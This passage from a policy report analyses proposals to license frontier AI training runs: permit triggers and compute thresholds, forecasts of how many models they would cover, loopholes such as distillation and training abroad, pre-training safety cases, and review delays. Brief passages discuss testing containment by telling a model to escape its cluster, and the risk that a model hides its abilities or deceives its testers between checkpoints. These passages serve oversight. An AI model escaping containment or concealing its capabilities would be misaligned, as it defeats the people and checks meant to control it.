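These accounts are compatible if the bill contains three separate checks. The imaginary company would obtain a charter once, then for each new model send the department a plan before training and ask for approval before release. On this reading, the charter works as a training permit for the company's first run, which could not lawfully begin without it. If the department also has to accept each plan before work begins, the company needs a training permit for every model, as under the 2024 Act. If the company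 only has to submit the plan, the department would enforce that duty and decide whether to approve each release, but it would not approve later training runs.

The published descriptions do not make clear whether the bill requires approval for each training run, and the department might have to decide this in its own rules. "Submit" suggests notification, but "final approval" could imply that officials also give an earlier approval. The safest description of the bill is a company license with a required approval before release, which the department might be able to turn into a permit for each run.

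Chartered companies would also have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers, according to Wilkins. The department could therefore learn a lot about a training run while it was under way, and might have less need to decide everything beforehand.

The sponsors' summary contains no deadline for deciding on a charter, a plan or a release, and press accounts of the bill do not report one. If the bill has none, a developer could not estimate how long it would wait, whereas the 2024 draft gave applicants a time frame they could use for planning.

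Few companies would risk training without permission. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk says would force it to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. According to Wilkins, the bill could also bar individual employees from the industry for 10 years. This ban might deter researchers most, because they could more easily imagine losing their careers than going to prison.

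### Two outlines of a licensing system

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework that called for an independent oversight body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a license, a company would have to maintain programs for managing risks, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents. The framework was a short statement of principles and did not specify that a developer must wait for approval before each training run, though people often cite it as a proposal to license AI training.

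*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 policy plan from the London-based campaign group ControlAI, proposed one license for training models above a set size, another for operating large computing facilities and a third for new applications of a model. The Center for AI Policy's draft divides permits similarly but adds a separate one for holding model weights. ControlAI intended its licensing system for governments in general, as a first step toward an international system to prevent superintelligence, so it left much of the procedure to national regulators.

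| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | If the agency does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Advanced AI Act (2024) | A dangerous capability, or capabilities at or near the frontier | Three randomly chosen officials in a new agency | 60 days, as a target | The developer apparently keeps waiting |
| Responsible AI Act (2025) | At least $1 billion spent on training | A new federal office, relying on private audits | Unclear | Unclear |
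| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | 10^25 operations, adjustable | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | None reported | No training without a charter; unclear for a chartered company's later runs |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | General-purpose models such as GPT-4, and high-risk uses | An independent oversight body | None | Not addressed |
| ControlAI's plan (2024) | A training run above a set size | A national regulator | Unclear | Presumably no training |

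## Which training runs would need a permit, and how developers could do without one

A law can require a permit for training runs that exceed a set number of computing operations or amount of spending. A higher threshold means fewer applications, but it also lets developers build more capable models without applying.

The proposals described so far have triggers ranging from 10^24 operations to $1 billion. The imaginary company's run of 2.3 × 10^26 operations exceeds all the compute triggers. Its cost can be estimated from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which prices an H100 chip with its share of servers and networking at $24,000 to $48,000 and assumes that hardware loses 36% of its value a year. Over a 90-day run, 100,000 chips would lose about $210 million to $430 million in value, not counting electricity and salaries. The company would need a permit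 under a $100 million trigger but not under a $1 billion one.

At those prices, $100 million buys roughly 0.5 to 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so that trigger is close to 10^26 operations. A $1 billion trigger is close to 10^27, about twice the size of the largest known run. Newer chips perform more operations per dollar, which raises the number of operations each trigger allows.

### How many models each trigger would cover

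The most detailed forecast is in Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They assumed that the computing power used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that 40% of it would go to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027. They then divided the training share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

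| Trigger | H100-class chips that reach it in 90 days | Public models above it | Median forecast, end of 2026 | Median forecast, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 430 | 19 by the end of 2023 | More than 77 | More than 165 |
| 10^25 operations | 4,300 | 33 in mid-2025 | 77 | 165 |
| 10^26 operations | 43,000 | 3 in May 2026 | 24 | 81 |
| $100 million | 23,000 to 47,000 | Unknown | About 24 | 81 or fewer |
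| $1 billion | 230,000 to 470,000 | Unknown | About 2 | 27 or fewer |

The totals are cumulative and worldwide. The spending rows are rough because they use the forecasts for 10^26 and 10^27 operations. The 10^24 row gives only a minimum, because every model above 10^25 is also above 10^24.

The number of new models each year matters more to a permit office than the total. The medians imply 17 new models above 10^26 operations in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. For the 10^25 threshold, the figures are 32, 40 and 48. The 90% interval for the total above 10^26 at the end of 2028 is wide, from 45 to 148.

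Epoch AI used another method. It projected the size of the largest run from spending, chip prices and training time, then assumed that other models would be distributed below it much as in the past. Its median projection was about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure was 61 in its conservative scenario, where investment levels off, and 528 in its aggressive scenario.

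Public counts are running well below both forecasts. Kumar and Manning's low estimate for the end of 2026 was 12 models above 10^26, but CSIS reported only three in May. Companies have probably trained fewer such models than forecast, since they shifted effort away from ever-larger pre-training runs, but secrecy also explains part of the gap. When Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 in mid-2025, it had high-precision estimates for only nine of them, and it could not rule out that another 22 models also exceeded the threshold. CSIS's later figure of about 18 models above 10^25 must reflect stricter counting, because a cumulative total cannot fall.

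I would not put much weight on the forecasts' track record either.

Kumar and Manning fitted their model to data from 2020 to 2023, and its intervals contained every historical count from those same years. A regulator would at least get true figures from developers, including for models that never reach the public.

Any fixed trigger will cover more runs over time. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so frontier runs grow tenfold relative to a fixed number of operations in about 17 months. Training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, so tenfold growth relative to a fixed spending trigger takes about 22 months. But a spending trigger lets through larger runs each year as computing gets cheaper.

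Lawmakers could instead tie the trigger to the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning expect that a trigger set at a tenth of that run's computation would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Grok 4's training run is the largest known, so the trigger would now be 5 × 10^25 operations. The regulator would have to publish the figure, since developers don't know the size of their competitors' secret runs.

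### What counts as one run

These forecasts count each model once, but a developer trains many times on the way to a model and afterward.

Large training runs sometimes go wrong, and the developer has to go back to a saved copy or start again. Requiring a new permit for each restart would penalize developers for bad luck. But if restarts never required one, a developer could change the design substantially and call it the same run.

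A rule that covers any computation above the threshold, including research experiments, could produce a very large number of applications. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so under a 10^25 trigger that site could generate 276 applications a year. It could complete only about five runs a month at 10^26 operations each. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. Companies wouldn't use a whole data center this way, but the calculation shows how many applications a low trigger could produce when combined with a broad definition.

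**Reinforcement learning after pre-training.** If the law measures each stage separately, a developer could spend 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and the same number on reinforcement learning without reaching 10^26 in either stage. Adding the stages together prevents this. Doing so matters more than it used to. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes GPT-5's relatively small training compute to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model.

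**Distillation.** A developer trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the computing. If all of the teacher's computing counts toward the student's total, models that took very little computing to train will need permits, but if none of it counts, a model with nearly the same abilities as its teacher can escape review. A middle course is to count the computing used to generate the teacher's outputs, as the EU does for synthetic data.

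**Merged models.** Developers can combine models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation. A law could add up the operations used to train all the parent models, counting any shared ancestor only once.

**Continual updates.** Once a model's running total has passed the threshold, every later update, however small, adds to a model already above it. Unless the rules set a minimum amount of new training, a company could need a permit for a minor correction.

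Suppose the imaginary company does several training runs in a year under a 10^26 trigger. One possible law requires a permit for each new model, and that permit also covers retries and later training. Another requires a separate permit for every run that produces or extends a model whose total training compute is above the trigger.

| What the company does | Operations | Permits, counted by model | Permits, counted by run |
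|---|---|---|---|
| Starts pre-training, then abandons it because of a fault | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1 | 1 |
| Starts again and finishes | 2.3 × 10^26 | 0 | 1 |
| Adds reinforcement learning before release | 4 × 10^25 | 0 | 1 |
| Updates the model six months later | 3 × 10^25 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **1** | **4** |

If ten companies had similar years, the regulator would get ten applications under one law and forty under the other, where waits would be longer. The extra reviews would also come at worse times, since a company can apply for its first permit while it is still installing chips, but the review before reinforcement learning would delay a model that is already half finished.

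Counting by model can also miss improvements made after a model's release. Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of K3, and it beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index of benchmarks, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Epoch AI's counting rule treats such pairs as one model, so a permit law that copied it would not have required a new review for K3.1 Pro.

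A permit with a compute ceiling looks like the best compromise. It would cover one model up to a stated number of operations, including those used for retries and post-training, and the developer would apply again only to exceed that number. Developers would have reason to ask for a high ceiling, so the regulator would need to demand stronger safeguards for higher ones.

### Better algorithms below the threshold

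A developer can also make a more capable model without a larger run, by using better algorithms and data. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Published estimates for pre-training range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold annual fall, based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute.

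Under a 10^26 trigger, a capability that takes 10^27 operations today would require a permit. If the number of operations needed fell tenfold each year, developers could reach that capability without a permit in a year. At a twofold annual reduction it would take a little over three years, and at fiftyfold about seven months. At any of these rates, a fixed trigger gives a regulator only temporary control over a given capability.

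Progress might be slower if developers really had to stay below the line. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested individual innovations behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, these accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Much of the remainder seems to depend on scale. For example, the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, over an older design grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Developers confined to smaller runs would miss some of these gains. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, a millionth of the lowest trigger considered here, so they provide little evidence of how much a developer would lose by stopping at 10^25 rather than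 10^27.

The measured rates also come from a period when developers could train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones. Epoch AI estimates that training on a frontier model's outputs can reduce the computing needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Smaller models lose more ability in this process, which is called distillation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science questions, while a model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. If a permit system delayed the largest models, smaller developers would have weaker models to learn from.

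Neither point justifies a fixed compute threshold. Better data can improve a small model directly, and Epoch AI notes that capabilities rose over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. The size of a training run is already an unreliable guide to which model is best. Grok 4 had a larger pre-training run than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, but evaluators did not find it markedly better, as Transformer reported.

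### More computing at the time of use

A training permit doesn't limit how much computing a finished model uses to answer a question. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and a developer can run many copies of a model on one task. A regulator could therefore approve or exempt a training run and later find that the model can do much more than expected.

Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Some of the difference comes from the additional reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models, rather than from computing at the time of use. Epoch AI judged reasoning models to be as big an improvement as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

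The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while general AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

When many people use a model, longer reasoning costs more than a better model would, because developers pay for training once but pay for longer reasoning every time someone asks a question. Longer reasoning is therefore more useful for applying a lot of intelligence to a few valuable problems, including AI research, than for serving millions of customers cheaply. It can also improve training, since a model that reasons for longer can produce better examples for the next one.

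### Training abroad

No country requires a permit for large AI training runs, so there is no record of developers moving abroad to avoid one. The obstacles to moving are mostly physical. A company would need tens of thousands of chips in another country, and a new gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. Renting existing capacity would be faster, but only if a provider had enough available.

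Lawmakers could also apply the permit to American companies wherever they train. That would cover much of the world's AI computing capacity, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of it at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. A law could require these companies to check for a permit before renting a large cluster to anyone, at home or abroad. American firms moving their training overseas therefore seems a smaller problem than competition from foreign developers that the law can't reach.

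Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones, but enough to exceed the triggers. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI. That is about 105,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the imaginary company has. At similar efficiency, it could complete the 2.3 × 10^26 run in about 90 days.

### How far Chinese and open-weight models trail

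The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Estimates of how far such models trail the best closed ones vary by a factor of about three.

| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and earlier frontier scores | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models on its capability index | 4 months |
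| CAISI, tests in April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and leading US models | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Open and closed models on public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| The same analysis | Open and closed models on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest and most recent figure, and puts the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. Epoch AI describes its four-month gap as similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The eight-month estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

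Results in *How far behind are open models?* differed between public and private tests, which suggests that some of the apparent closeness comes from developers tuning their models to well-known benchmarks. Government testers also found a larger gap in hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models. Open models could therefore be three months behind on ordinary work and further behind on the abilities that a permit is meant to control. Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) reports that some analysts expected the overall gap to shrink to "weeks".

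A single 60-day delay to American models would use up about two-thirds of a 93-day lead, but only a quarter of an eight-month one. This assumes that Chinese developers would keep to their own schedule, which is doubtful. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and foreign labs also copy methods that American labs have shown to work. Chinese developers would have less to copy if American labs slowed down, but they would still have their own researchers and data centers. The lead would therefore probably shrink, but by less than the full delay.

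Customers might not wait for the delayed American models, since most corporate work does not need the most capable model. Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenRouter's users are not typical of all AI customers, but the figures show that switching is practical.

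American developers could also build on these models. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that released weights let other organizations host and modify a model. If a company downloads a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds 10^24 of its own, whether it needs a permit under a 10^26 trigger depends on which operations the law counts. It doesn't need one if only its own operations count. If the original training counts too, the company needs a permit but may have no way of knowing the total, since the foreign developer doesn't have to publish it.

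### Lower thresholds, capability tests and international agreement

The regulator could lower the threshold as algorithms improve. If they became ten times more efficient each year, it would have to cut a 10^26 threshold to 10^25 after one year and 10^24 after two to keep covering the same capability. The number of chips needed to reach the threshold in 90 days would fall from 43,000 to 430 over those two years. The law would then cover universities and many ordinary companies, and the office would receive far more than the few dozen applications a year it was built to handle.

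Tying the threshold to the largest run would instead raise it as the frontier advances. Kumar and Manning point out that whether it should rise or fall depends on where the danger comes from. If models become dangerous at some absolute level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall. If the main danger is that the newest models can do things nobody has seen or prepared for, it can rise. Both dangers are plausible, and a single threshold can't address both.

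Capability triggers address the danger directly. A law could require approval for any model that passes certain tests, whatever its size, which would cover efficient small models and those built on foreign weights. Testers could also give a model plenty of time and computing power for each answer, so that the results better reflected what users could later get it to do. But tests need a trained model, so a capability trigger is better suited to deciding whether a developer may continue training or release a model than whether it may start. A sensible law would use compute to decide who must apply in advance, and tests during training to catch models that turn out more capable than expected for their size.

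Countries would need to coordinate their permit rules to address foreign competition. If the United States and China set the same permit threshold, developers would gain little by moving between them, and neither country would lose ground by waiting. China's government might find this somewhat appealing, since a common limit would hold back the leader more than the followers. American companies would object for the same reason.

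Each side would also want to check that the other was complying. At 10^26 operations this looks feasible, because runs of that size need large sites, and Epoch AI already tracks such data centers using satellite images and building permits. But satellite images don't show what the chips are doing, so an agreement would need inspections or some technical means of monitoring them. Checking would become much harder if governments lowered the threshold as algorithms improved, because a cluster of 430 chips fits in an ordinary commercial building.

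## What a regulator would decide on before a model exists

A company that applies for a training permit has no model to show the regulator, so the regulator has to decide from other material, such as a plan for the run, a prediction of what it will produce, and information about the company's staff and data center. Agencies that approve products usually have more evidence. Aviation officials can have their own pilots fly a new aircraft, and drug officials can read the results of clinical trials. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, defines approval regulation by its reliance on experiments with the product.

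### The criteria in the 2024 Act

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, the model bill that would require four permits for each high-concern system, has a fairly full list of what a regulator could consider before training. According to thezvi, officials would score a training application on eight considerations.

The imaginary company planning a run of 2.3 × 10^26 operations would have to specify the most its model should be able to do and explain why a model with those abilities would be safe. It could set maximum scores on tests of hacking or biology, and support them with results from its previous model and from smaller versions trained on the same data. But the draft covers *intended* capabilities, and a company can state its intentions honestly and still build a model with different abilities. The stated maximum is mostly useful later, when officials can compare the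 real model with it.

Officials would also look for a theory that predicts how the model's abilities will develop. A graph extending the results of smaller runs to the planned size would be some evidence. Predictions the company recorded before its earlier runs, compared with the actual results, would be better evidence. A separate scoring factor covers the applicant's "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities", which a new company would have almost no way to show.

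The plan for unexpected results is easier to judge. The draft called for a procedure for responding when results differ from the prediction, up to a complete halt and a report to the government. A convincing plan would specify which test scores trigger a pause and who can order one. Officials could watch the company rehearse a halt on a small run.

The compute budget is the easiest item to check. Officials could compare the planned chips and schedule with the company's cloud contracts and power supply. The United Nations (2025) includes the properties of a training run and the size of computing resources among the claims that a verification system could cover. However, the budget is weak evidence of how dangerous a model would be. Heim argues that regulators should use training compute to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and rely on evaluations and risk assessments to choose safeguards.

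The company would also have to explain how it would stop the model from escaping during training. It could show that the cluster has no open connection to the internet, and hire attackers to look for a way in or out. It could also put its best existing model on the cluster and instruct it to get out. Even if that model fails, a stronger one might succeed, so Salvador wants safeguards that would hold against abilities somewhat beyond the predicted ones.

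The remaining considerations are who receives information about the run and how the company detects unauthorized access. An inspector can check both on site.

Much of this list concerns the company and its buildings, which already exist when the company applies. But how strong the safeguards must be depends on the prediction about the model. A data center that can keep out ordinary criminals may be adequate for a modest model but inadequate for one that a rival state wants to steal. If the prediction is too low, officials could check every safeguard correctly and still approve a run with too few of them.

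### How well developers can predict abilities

Before training a large model, developers can predict its loss well. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, averaged over many examples, and it falls along a smooth curve as computing and data increase. A company can therefore train several small models, fit a curve to their results, and estimate the loss of a much larger one. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes this decline as reliable and adds that loss corresponds reasonably well to performance on many practical tasks.

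Predictions of the abilities themselves are rougher, and have been both too high and too low. Caputo writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reportedly got less than they had hoped from their large pre-training runs of late 2024, although few forecasters could have had better data or more money at stake. Models also occasionally show abilities that nobody predicted.

Such misses can occur when methods change, because a curve fitted to older models does not account for the change. Reasoning models, for example, used new methods to raise benchmark scores at about the time when larger pre-training runs were disappointing, as Caputo notes.

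Dangerous abilities are harder to predict than average performance. Small models often fail every attempt at a hard task, which leaves a forecaster no trend to extend, and success can then rise quickly. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps, all of which have to work. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, at 95% it succeeds 36%, and at 99% it succeeds 82%. A forecaster who expected 90% per step when the true figure was 95% would underestimate the attack's success rate by a factor of about three. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so the true figures would differ, but the same problem arises with any task that needs a long series of successes.

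People can also add abilities after training. Salvador gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets the model to work through a problem in steps. This technique immediately improved every sufficiently capable model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software. An accurate forecast of a model's abilities could therefore still be too low for the product that uses it.

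Forecasts can still help a regulator, though they work better for catching surprises during training than as proof of safety. Salvador would have applicants predict test scores at several points in the run, with a tolerance range for each. If a score fell outside its range, the developer would have to revise the forecast, and a big enough surprise could stop the run. Applicants would have reason to be accurate, since a high forecast means paying for unnecessary safeguards and a low one risks a pause. They would also be tempted to give very wide ranges, which Salvador might accept for novel models. An agency could discourage this by requiring safeguards suited to the top of the range.

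At least one developer's safety framework already includes estimates of when its models may reach higher risk tiers (METR, 2025). For some risks, though, a numerical estimate would be falsely precise. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommends quantitative estimates where risk managers can make them, and systematic scenarios where the error bars are unacceptably large.

### Writing a safety case without a model

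A developer could organize its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write safety cases for submarines, railways and air traffic control. The main claim branches into smaller claims, and each branch ends in evidence, such as a test result. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument a developer could make about an AI system.

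| Argument | Main claim | Evidence available before training |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Tests of weaker models, plus a forecast |
| Control | Safeguards would prevent the system from causing one | Tests of the safeguards on existing models |
| Trustworthiness | The system would behave well even if it could do harm | Very little |
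| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe | Their opinion of the plan |

An inability argument normally starts with a red team, people who try to find ways to cause harm with the system. Before training, they have only older or smaller models to test. As with the benchmark comparison in SB 1047's first draft, testing these could be enough for a company behind the frontier but not for one at the frontier.

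Small doubts also add up quickly in a safety case. Salvador describes a method in which regulators give each claim a probability and combine the probabilities. If a case depends on 20 claims, each 99.7% likely to be true, the whole case is about 94% likely to hold. This assumes the claims fail independently, but one wrong forecast could undermine many of them at once.

A developer can't write a convincing safety case for a finished frontier model before training it, but it can write one for the narrower claim that the run will be safe until the next test. Until then, nobody outside the company can use the model, the model stays on isolated machines, and staff can stop the run. The developer would then extend the case after each test. This approach depends heavily on containment, and it would fail if a model hid its abilities from the testers.

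### The dispute over approval regulation

Salvador proposes one approval before training and another before deployment, modeled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer planning a run above 10^26 operations would apply to a new federal agency. Its application would include the model's design and data, an exact training schedule, the predicted test scores, the safeguards, and the data center's security. A board of officials and independent experts would decide whether to authorize the run.

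During training, the developer and the agency would agree on the requirements the finished model must meet and the experiments that would show whether it meets them. In drug development, by contrast, the drug regulator may take up to 30 days to review the plan for each phase of trials before that phase begins. After training, the agency would get full access to the model and repeat a sample of the developer's experiments before allowing deployment.

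In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the Food and Drug Administration, and Carson Ezell doubt that approval regulation suits AI. They argue that it operates with "large samples and well-defined risks", which AI lacks. The FDA can estimate how often a drug will cause heart problems because it has a century of records and an office of statisticians. An AI regulator would have a few years of experience with products that keep changing. It might also assume that future harms will look like past ones, and it could have to oversee a number of firms "so large as to defy manageability".

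Carpenter and Ezell also see advantages in requiring approval. A firm that needs approval for a stream of new products has a strong incentive to behave well in front of the regulator and will test more than it otherwise would. This should apply especially to AI developers, whose models go out of date within a year or so.

Salvador accepts much of the criticism, rating both writing a complete list of safety requirements and showing that a model meets them as "deep" challenges. Salvador gives the number of firms the mildest rating, "shallow", because frontier training is so expensive. But the same paper estimates that the cost of building a model as capable as one at the 10^26 threshold would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028, which is hard to reconcile with that rating. The number of firms would stay small only if the regulator chose not to regulate such models.

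The objection about evidence is strongest if officials try to judge before training whether the model itself will be safe. It is much weaker if they judge site security, containment and the developer's commitment to stop under stated conditions, since inspectors in other industries routinely judge such things. Even supporters of licensing tend to treat approval before training as an addition to approval before release. Salvador suggests that a first version might require approval only before release, with approval before training added once models become more attractive to thieves. Anderljung and colleagues, in a passage that the AI Now Institute quotes, propose a license for wide deployment "and potentially to develop it as well".

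### Fixed rules, scores and checkpoints

A legislature could give officials fixed requirements to apply, let them weigh a list of factors as the 2024 Act does, or have them approve a run in stages. No agency has tried any of these on AI training, so the comparison below is based on how each would work.

| | Fixed rules | Scored discretion | Approval with checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast | Slow | Fast start, possible pauses |
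| Predictability | High | Low | High for starting, lower for finishing |
| Room for favoritism | Small, except when writing the rules | Large | Moderate |
| Dangerous runs likely to get through | Those with dangers the rules omit | Those with persuasive applicants | Those that pass or evade the tests |
| Safe runs likely to suffer | Unusual designs | Unfamiliar or unpopular applicants | Those that trigger a false alarm |

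The Future of Life Institute (2023) proposed fixed tiers with separate requirements for training and deployment. A developer of a model in the second-lowest tier, for example, would register with a national authority before training and undergo safety audits before deployment. Companies know in advance what such rules require, but the rules go out of date. The Institute for Law & AI calls the resulting mismatch between a rule and its purpose "governance misspecification". thezvi writes that if officials may not ask whether a company is acting in bad faith, the rules have to be stricter for everyone.

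Discretion would let officials ask that question, but they could also use it against companies they dislike. Thezvi worried that the 2024 draft would let a government deny Elon Musk a permit or shut out newcomers. He wanted clear requirements to replace many of the scored factors, because a company could assemble enormous resources for a run without knowing what score it needed.

Events in 2026 make the worry about favoritism more concrete. In August the Trump administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier developers and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, regards the framework as a licensing system and accuses the administration of punishing Anthropic with export controls. The libertarian Cato Institute has similar objections to the administration's vetting, and argues that even a strict process set up by Congress would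 give companies published reasons and a chance to appeal. These are critics' accounts, and they concern finished models. But a training permit would give officials more room for favoritism, because outsiders can't test a forecast about an untrained model the way they can test a released one.

Established companies could also benefit even if officials are unbiased. Salvador notes that in other industries, firms that frequently apply tend to get approval faster and with less evidence.

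Approval in stages would supply some of the missing evidence. Avin's *AI Regulation* describes a process in which a developer obtains permission, trains a minimal version of the model and submits it to outside evaluators. If they find unexpected risky behavior, development stops. Otherwise the developer trains larger versions and sends checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) for evaluation.

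The imaginary company could train a small version at 1% of the final size in less than a day on its full cluster, and one at 10% in nine days. Evaluation would probably take longer than the training, but the company could have it done while still installing chips.

During the main run, testing each time the model's total training doubles would be better than testing at even intervals, because the total grows fastest in percentage terms at the beginning. The company would reach 10% of its planned operations on day 9 and half on day 45, so the tests would fall on about days 3, 6, 11, 23 and 45. If training stopped for three days each time, the run would take 105 days instead of 90, and the idle chips would lose roughly $35 million to $70 million in value at the hardware prices used earlier. The company could avoid most of this delay and loss by continuing to train during the later tests. Three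 extra days would double the model's total training on day 3, but add only 7% on day 45.

The tests would have to be demanding. Salvador recommends fine-tuning each checkpoint before testing it, because tests of an unfinished model often fail to reveal what it can do. Avin says his plan doesn't address the danger that a model could begin to deceive its developers between one step and the next without warning.

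Checkpoints during training would do most to limit the harm from mistakes. Suppose 20 companies apply and one of the runs is dangerous. If officials reject a dangerous run 80% of the time and wrongly reject a safe one 10% of the time, they will on average reject 0.8 dangerous runs and 1.9 safe ones. About 70% of the rejections would be mistakes, and the dangerous run would still go ahead one time in five. With checkpoints, a company would lose some days of training to a false alarm instead of the whole run, and officials would get further chances to catch the dangerous one. But they would have to stop a run on which the company had already spent heavily, which is harder than refusing permission at the start.

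### A criterion that nobody can meet

The length of a review matters only if an applicant has some chance of passing. If a company can reapply at once, with the same chance each time, then on average:

total wait = review time ÷ chance of approval

Suppose a review takes 60 days and a rejected company reapplies immediately. A company that is certain to pass waits 60 days. With a 50% chance of passing each review, the average wait is 120 days, and with a 10% chance it is 600. A company with no chance of passing is never approved, even if the review is cut to a week.

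A legislature could unintentionally set a criterion that developers can't show they meet before training. The FAA limits the expected number of casualties from a commercial space launch to 0.0001, which engineers can calculate from the likely effects of debris, toxic gas and explosions. Suppose an AI regulator similarly required the chance of a serious accident in any single use of a model to be below 1 in 10,000. To show this by testing, with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 30,000 independent trials without an accident, and it can't run any of them until the model is trained.

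A demand for mathematical proof would have the same effect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes what a proof would need: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier to check one against the other. Engineers might manage this for a system with a narrow job, but nobody has a mathematical model of everything a general-purpose AI might affect. If the agency under the 2024 Act had required such proofs for its top tier, it would have banned those systems.

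Salvador mentions a more achievable standard from other dangerous industries, which requires developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable and keep it below a clearly unacceptable level. This standard is somewhat less predictable because officials would have to judge what is practicable. Legislators who want a permit system and not a ban could test their criteria on models that have been in public use for years, using only what the developers knew before training. If none of those models would have received a permit, the criteria amount to a ban.

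## How review queues and staffing set the waiting time

A 60-day review, as in the earlier examples, means a 60-day wait only if officials start on the application as soon as it arrives. Even a company with a strong application could wait much longer if the agency has too few reviewers or too many other cases.

### The parts of the wait

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), a Senate bill that expired without passing, contains the most detailed timetable in a US bill. It would have required approval before release, rather than before training, for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but an office that issued training permits would go through much the same steps.

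| Part | What happens | Evidence on its length |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-writing | The agency writes its standards and tests, mostly before the first application | One year in S. 5616 |
| Completeness check | Staff decide whether to accept the application | Apparently no limit in S. 5616 |
| Waiting | The application sits behind others | Depends on the queue |
| Evaluation | Experts examine the evidence | 7 and 22 days for two finished models in 2026 |
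| Requests for information | The company answers questions | Apparently no limit on their number in S. 5616 |
| Appeal | The agency or a court looks again | 90 days for a second review in S. 5616 |

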